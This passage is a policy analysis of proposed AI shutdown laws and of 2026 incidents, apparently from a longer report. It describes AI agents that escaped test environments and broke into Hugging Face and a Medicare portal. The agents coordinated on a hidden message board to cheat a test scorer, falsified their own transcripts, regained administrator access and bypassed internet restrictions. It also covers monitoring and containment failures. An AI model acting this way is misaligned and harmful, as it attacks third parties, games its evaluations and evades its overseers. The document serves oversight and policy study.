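Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the bill might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gave two reasons. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during an internal test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model it was testing.

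The bill's text only weakly supports the point about release. It defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power alone. The definition of a covered company does include offering a system to others, but OpenAI could meet it through the models it already sells. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with the unreleased model. OpenAI could still argue that "such technology" must refer to the same system throughout.

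The exclusion for testing is harder for CISA to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", and CISA could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's machines. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or require to be controlled. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were pursuing the sort of goal it had given them, since the evaluation prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. A court could decide either way, so a company that received an order during such an incident would have a reasonable argument against it.

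CISA couldn't close this gap by issuing a rule. Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text lets it redefine only which companies and systems are covered. Congress could close the gap by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Academics have proposed a different kind of trigger, tied to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of an incident that undermines the argument. If OpenAI's safety case had assumed that agents under test could not get out, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 24 hours, whether or not it caused measurable harm. Because developers write their own safety cases, they could claim very little and so have little to report. A regulator would therefore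 have to review each case in advance.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut a system down. The Senate blocked the bill in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have introduced two bills in the House. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the standards body NIST to write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Common Dreams noted that the guidelines would be voluntary. The bill would mainly help with noticing problems. With real-time monitoring, Northgate might have noticed its problem before the cloud company's invoice arrived.

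Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before first releasing it or after substantially modifying it, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

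If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the restriction stays in place if officials do not respond. Permission by default protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also lets a developer release a dangerous model if an understaffed agency fails to act in time. Like the June executive order, the review is weak on agents that escape during testing.

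Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established clear rules. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

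This pause doesn't require an incident to begin, so nobody can miss an emergency by waiting for proof of one. The risk is instead that it lasts too long, because it ends only when an agency opens, and a hostile president or Senate could delay that for years by refusing to staff it. The ban also requires someone to determine when a system matches human performance "across a broad range of domains", and AI researchers have argued for decades about how to measure that.

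### California's recommendations

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed the change to growing public alarm. He also asked how the state could extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", the gap in California's present law.

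Newsom unveiled the recommendations on 18 November. They include a shutdown power, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they can shut their models down. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use its shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

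California's proposed trigger is more carefully drawn than the one in H.R. 9917. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency, reports that officials could act before harm occurs, but only with "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the imminent danger has passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate the incident.

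Strong evidence of a future event is hard to get, especially when the developer holds the logs. The plan partly addresses this by giving licensed testers access to the models and sending their unredacted findings to the state. Without those testers, the trigger might be too strict to use.

| Proposal | Condition | Who decides | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary or a court |
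| American AI Security Act | A covered model is about to be released, or has been substantially modified | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | The developer carries out the recommendations, or the government misses its deadline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development is under way | Congress, in the act itself | For the pause, a working regulator with clear rules; the ban is permanent |
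| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | The danger passes, or a court blocks the order |

### Objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has long criticised how presidents use emergency powers, which tend to outlast the emergencies themselves. H.R. 9917 would give such critics much to object to. The Secretary of Homeland Security serves at the president's pleasure and could use an order under the bill to punish a company that had annoyed the White House. The Secretary would only have to determine that one of the company's systems had concealed an action or pursued an unintended goal, and an official could probably find an example in the logs of any large AI service.

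H.R. 9917 contains some safeguards. The company operates the switch, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency. The Secretary must report each order to Congress. A stronger argument for a dedicated shutdown power is that officials who lack one will stretch a general power. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreign nationals away from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic ended up suspending the models for everyone. A statute with a defined trigger could do less collateral damage. This argument supports a well-drafted power, and H.R. 9917 would need at least an expiry date for orders to qualify. Congress could copy the seven-day limit on Britain's emergency regulations but have a judge, rather than the legislature, approve any extension.

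TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would interrupt companies that build their operations on frontier models. The bill tells CISA to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version might share the fault. CISA could also consider the requirement and not impose it, so a firm duty to maintain a tested fallback would be safer for users such as hospitals.

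In July, President Trump said that China had "virtually no controls" and that he didn't want restrictions that would put America second, according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). The claim about China is wrong, since its regulators can already suspend a public AI service. Roll Call quoted Moran as arguing that AI should keep advancing but that humans must keep the ability to control it. A duty to maintain a shutdown switch seems compatible with both aims, since a switch should cost little compared with a $100 million training run. The aims would be harder to reconcile if an order kept America's best model offline for months.

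Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News, in remarks that Giella quoted, that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and that he would rather see mandatory monitoring. Monitoring is certainly necessary, since nobody can order a stop to something they haven't noticed. But if AI systems don't yet resist shutdown, as he says, that is also the best argument for shutdown orders, because they work only while developers can still carry them out.

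### Congress and the president

Lieu wants his bill passed in the lame-duck session, before the current Congress ends on 3 January and unpassed bills lapse. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, so reintroduction next year looks more likely. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take over in January. Lieu will be better placed to advance the bill then, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

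Sanders plans to bring his bill back in January. It has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). He made that declaration on the Senate floor on 2 December, but under federal law only the president can formally declare a national emergency.

A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee a shutdown power. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. A kill switch is one idea, alongside safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should displace state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk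 transparency, audits and incident reporting. That could block California's 48-hour reports. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text for it.

Trump has spoken favorably about kill switches several times. Asked in an interview broadcast in April whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In July he told a reporter, "We're looking at controls." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quoted him in September as saying of robots that people would "always have something to stop them".

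None of these remarks commits him to letting an official order a company to stop. In September, he signed a voluntary accord with the industry's leaders and encouraged "self-policing". Before the elections, he also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the Democrats would need many Republicans. Moran, Lawler and Kennedy suggest that some can be found.

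California could move sooner. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and its Democratic-led legislature has passed more AI laws than any other state's. Governor Newsom is leaving office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign a shutdown power into law.

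## Case reports from 2026: a government stop order and the agent incidents

Congress and California were still debating new shutdown powers at the end of 2026, but there was already some practical experience to draw on. In June, the US government used export controls to get a developer to withdraw two models, which is evidence on whether officials can stop a model. That spring and summer, AI agents under test at Anthropic and OpenAI also broke into other organisations' computers, and in one case OpenAI took more than six weeks to find out. These incidents are evidence on whether anyone notices in time to intervene.

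### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was its most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials cited national security authorities and required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

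The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first major use of export controls against AI models rather than chips or hardware. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running.

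Anthropic said only that it had to do this to ensure compliance. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* added that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. That is plausible, since a payment card and an internet address show roughly where a customer is but not their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls on their users' nationality. The June order worked as a shutdown largely because Anthropic lacked such controls, so a developer that had them could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners and keep the model running for Americans.

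The government's stated fear was misuse, not loss of control. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found what officials considered a way round Fable's safeguards, which would give users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, but outsiders cannot easily check the government's side, because officials gave no details in their letter and described the evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

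From 28 June, about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July, 19 days after switching them off.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, set out the terms in a letter that The Indian Express quoted. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols, standards and releases for these models and future ones. The reported terms do not include a specific repair or a test for Fable to pass, so it is hard to tell whether the model had become safer or officials had become more comfortable with it. The government also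 gained a say in future releases, although the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory preclearance.

The conditions for this test of a stop order were about as easy as they could be. The models ran on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could end access by itself within hours. Both products were three days old, so customers had had little time to become dependent on them, and the older models remained available. Wilfully violating export controls is also a crime. Anthropic complied despite disagreeing publicly, which is mildly encouraging about incentives, but this also meant that no judge had to decide whether export controls reach this far.

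The directive would have been much less useful against a model that had escaped oversight, because it did not require Anthropic to stop running either model. If Mythos had been acting on its own inside the company's network, Anthropic could have complied fully by sending its foreign staff home and left Mythos running.

Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that this directive was neither transparent nor fair. It also claimed that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. That seems right if the standard was that any successful bypass of the safeguards justified a block, since Anthropic expects testers to eventually find a way around every safeguard now in use. The government never had to say whether that was its standard, which is a good reason to put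 the criteria for such directives in writing.

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. A few weeks later, a version of GPT-5.6 took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside one of OpenAI's own tests, to which the limit on customers did not apply.

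### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the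 test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. According to the account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's engineers had thought that the agents were trying to get the test solutions.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. At the time, it did not know whose model was responsible.

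Its staff also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the attack logs looked much like an attack. They used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. Open-weight models are harder to recall in an emergency, but in this case the responders could use one when the commercial models were blocked.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, because agents were interfering with the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while responding to the attack, which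 was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore traced the attack nine days after it began and a week after it ended, so its stop order came too late to protect Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. The attack had also begun to wind down on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many ended then. The incident might have been considerably worse if those runs had continued.

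### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that the company had several chances to act before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
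- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to agents communicating with one another, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

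OpenAI completed the first of the five steps in a response, noticing the problem, well before anyone was hurt. It failed at the second, deciding what to do. This is rather surprising because the usual reasons to hesitate were weak. The test had no customers, and stopping it would have meant losing some research time. By contrast, the head of engineering at Northgate had two hospitals to consider.

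OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had no rule that identified agents' unauthorised communication as a reason to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the message board was. The company has since promised measures that fit this failure well: severity levels that require escalation, clearer rules about who may pause a test, and software that ends a test if on-call staff don't answer an alert quickly.

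OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is easy to claim afterwards. An alert reached staff on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but they let the test continue.

### Stopping the models and checking the result

OpenAI took much longer to finish the shutdown than to start it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack, it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI was working on its own systems and had help from outside experts.

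Removing what the agents had left behind was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuilt some affected systems entirely. An off switch would have ended the first group's runs without removing what those agents left behind, which supports Gruetzemacher's advice to keep containment in place until the threat is gone.

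The circumstances still favoured OpenAI. It ran the models on machines it controlled, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being shut down. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents did falsify parts of their own records, but only to fool the automatic scorer. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have reason to deceive the responders as well, so we can infer little about how long OpenAI would need in that case from the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop.

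The outside investigation does not settle how well OpenAI responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at a short period in July. The agreed scope also left out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The dates of the missed warnings and of the shutdown therefore come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, since they are embarrassing.

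Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and well over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This model was one of those involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimated that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale as far as they could tell. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that it had made no undisclosed cuts important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged pressure not to be too harsh, because that might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

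### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and had not reached personal health records. The company learned of the access in August, when the attack prompted it to review earlier training incidents. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

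Nobody stopped this incident, because nobody knew about it at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Hugging Face, a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, caught the agents within days, but a government statistics portal is probably more typical of what an agent would come across.

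Kwon said OpenAI waited after August because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and because staff treated the matter as a technical one for their technical counterparts. He told the inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. In its next Australian case, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to a breach within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* linked the faster notice to new real-time monitoring of models in training. By then the prime minister had publicly criticised the company, so better monitoring was probably not the only reason.

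The government was also slow in some respects. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public in late September, around two weeks after OpenAI's email. Emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Emailing a general inbox is a poor way to report an incident, but a government that wants faster warnings also needs to provide a monitored address.

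### Anthropic's incidents and the ones nobody has found

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. At least 91 days passed between the earliest test and the public disclosure, though the affected organisations may have heard sooner. The June directive was meant to keep Mythos away from dangerous users, and it gave Anthropic no reason to change how it tested the model.

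Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had gone through "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and had found no breach of an Australian government website. This offers limited reassurance, because the company was searching its own records.

The known cases are probably not a representative sample, because they include only those that a capable victim detected or that a developer found and chose to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at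 least review the findings.

Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI told the inquiry's members that it was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. Information Age reported that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. A developer that couldn't afford such a search might never learn what its agents had done.

### The delays and the 15-day rule

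| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, while reviewing earlier incidents |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July, 9 days after the attack began | August, 44 to 74 days after the access |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it |
| Total delay | 9 days | 84 days |
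| When the public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |
| What ended the event | Hugging Face's containment and the end of many agents' runs | Nobody intervened at the time |

If a rule like California's, with a deadline of 15 days from discovery, had covered both events and required notice to the victim, it would have changed nothing at Hugging Face, where OpenAI gave notice on the day it knew. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met the deadline only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline on any possible discovery date.

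But between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 40 days at most. If the 15-day deadline had run from the event, it would have expired on 3 July, when OpenAI had nothing to report because it had not looked. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline. The New South Wales case, where OpenAI had both monitoring and a reason to hurry, suggests that a developer can report an incident within two days.

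A reporting rule would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case if it had covered near misses. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected the unauthorised activity to a test. A 72-hour deadline would have required the company to tell an official by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began, while a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 12 July, the second day of the attack. An official who read such a report in time might have asked why the test was still running.

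None of the three American state laws clearly requires a report of that kind, and even a developer that complied fully with them would not have had to tell the Australian government. Judging by the 100 notifications from one company, officials would receive a great many reports under a wider rule and would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

### What the Australian government did next

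Australia's government set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and began reviewing its own IT and cybersecurity systems. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI would support such a requirement because it would set clear expectations, and he admitted that the company had been inventing a standard for its voluntary notices as it went along. His comments are a fairly strong argument for a legal duty to report, particularly because OpenAI would have to comply with it.

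The inquiry also showed that a government has limited power over a foreign developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon instead. Kwon apologised and answered questions, but the committee was asking about a model OpenAI had tested abroad and records only OpenAI held.

The government is considering whether the Medicare breach also broke Australian law. That could be hard to establish, because the country's main computer-access offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and Kwon described the breach as an accident.

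## What AI companies have promised about pausing and what they have done

Australia's parliament could question OpenAI about its tests but not halt them. When a model runs on a foreign developer's own machines, the developer can usually stop it fastest. The leading AI companies have published policies on when they would order a stop, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times.

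### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a major cyberattack with little human help, and the company tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's parameters. Without them, the company holds back the release or stops developing the model.

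Sixteen companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly controls release. When a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", the company can make it generally available only after an internal body approves a safety case.

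OpenAI and Google DeepMind both left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy is vaguer. Under it, whether the company adopts its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

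In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It repeated the argument in a June essay, saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider deliberation (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

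The argument is reasonable, but a promise that depends on having a lead is least useful when the race is closest. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If none of them considers that a significant lead, a promise like Anthropic's would not oblige any of them to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still promises to stop in one situation. He believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). This promise is broader than a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is harder to hold him to because it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes.

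California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but the state may have trouble enforcing a promise to halt that appears only in a developer's voluntary policy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

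The frameworks also have a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, and Sam Altman has acknowledged that the industry's older policies concentrated on releasing finished models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes safety cases before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The company then has a safety case to check while the model is still in the laboratory.

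### The pauses of 2026

The table covers the main halts that the two companies announced or journalists reported. As far as public accounts show, the company itself made every decision to stop and any later decision to restart.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided to stop, and who judged that work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The attack on Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some work resumed fairly quickly; some was still paused on 18 August | OpenAI; OpenAI, one workload at a time |
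| OpenAI, August | The attack, and signs that a coming model might be Critical for cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI; OpenAI |
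| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported in September | OpenAI; no resumption reported at that time |
| Anthropic, July and August | Followed its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic; Anthropic |
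| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of pre-training for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic; Anthropic, which may extend the delay |

OpenAI's August pause was partial. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up research time and probably some future revenue, but it didn't have to turn away existing customers.

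It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework in handling Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities. OpenAI then required its strictest security for the model. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard, but some training and evaluation continued.

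OpenAI had found only that Astra *might* be Critical, so the duty to halt might not yet have applied. The company could also argue that the new security rules were the safeguards the framework told it to specify. Either defence may be right, but in its announcement OpenAI didn't invoke the halt clause or explain how it had applied the clause, and instead promised to revise the framework. A regulator trying to enforce the policy would have had to work out which rule the company thought it was following.

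The same announcement contains a much better trigger for pausing. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, the on-call staff who let a hacking test continue on 27 June would have needed a reason. The new targets add up to about one hour, whereas OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. Meeting the targets would be an improvement, but OpenAI wrote the rule as an expectation of its staff and can change it.

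### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced new protections, one of its models reached the internet during training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

After an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quoted the company's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to complete further tests of the system's defences. OpenAI also decided not to resume training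 the model involved.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and publicly disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, training had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause had lasted.

OpenAI seems to have used its 11-day training pause well. It set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The company told The Tribune (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and other outlets that it had fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

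OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and OpenAI was assessing its own work. The red-teaming results are better evidence than an assurance because they included failures, but nobody outside the company is known to have approved the restart.

### Do these pauses show that self-restraint works?

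The evidence that AI companies can be trusted to restrain themselves is much better now than in 2025. OpenAI paused repeatedly, which took computing power and interrupted other work. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models being monitored. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

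Critics object that the pauses were short, that the companies judged their own readiness, and that they stopped only after something had gone wrong. The last criticism is fair for OpenAI's July pause, which began after agents had broken into another company. It is weaker for the September pause, which OpenAI began because an assumption in its safety case had failed, and OpenAI reported that it had contained that incident. Stopping all work of this kind after a near miss is better than waiting until someone is harmed.

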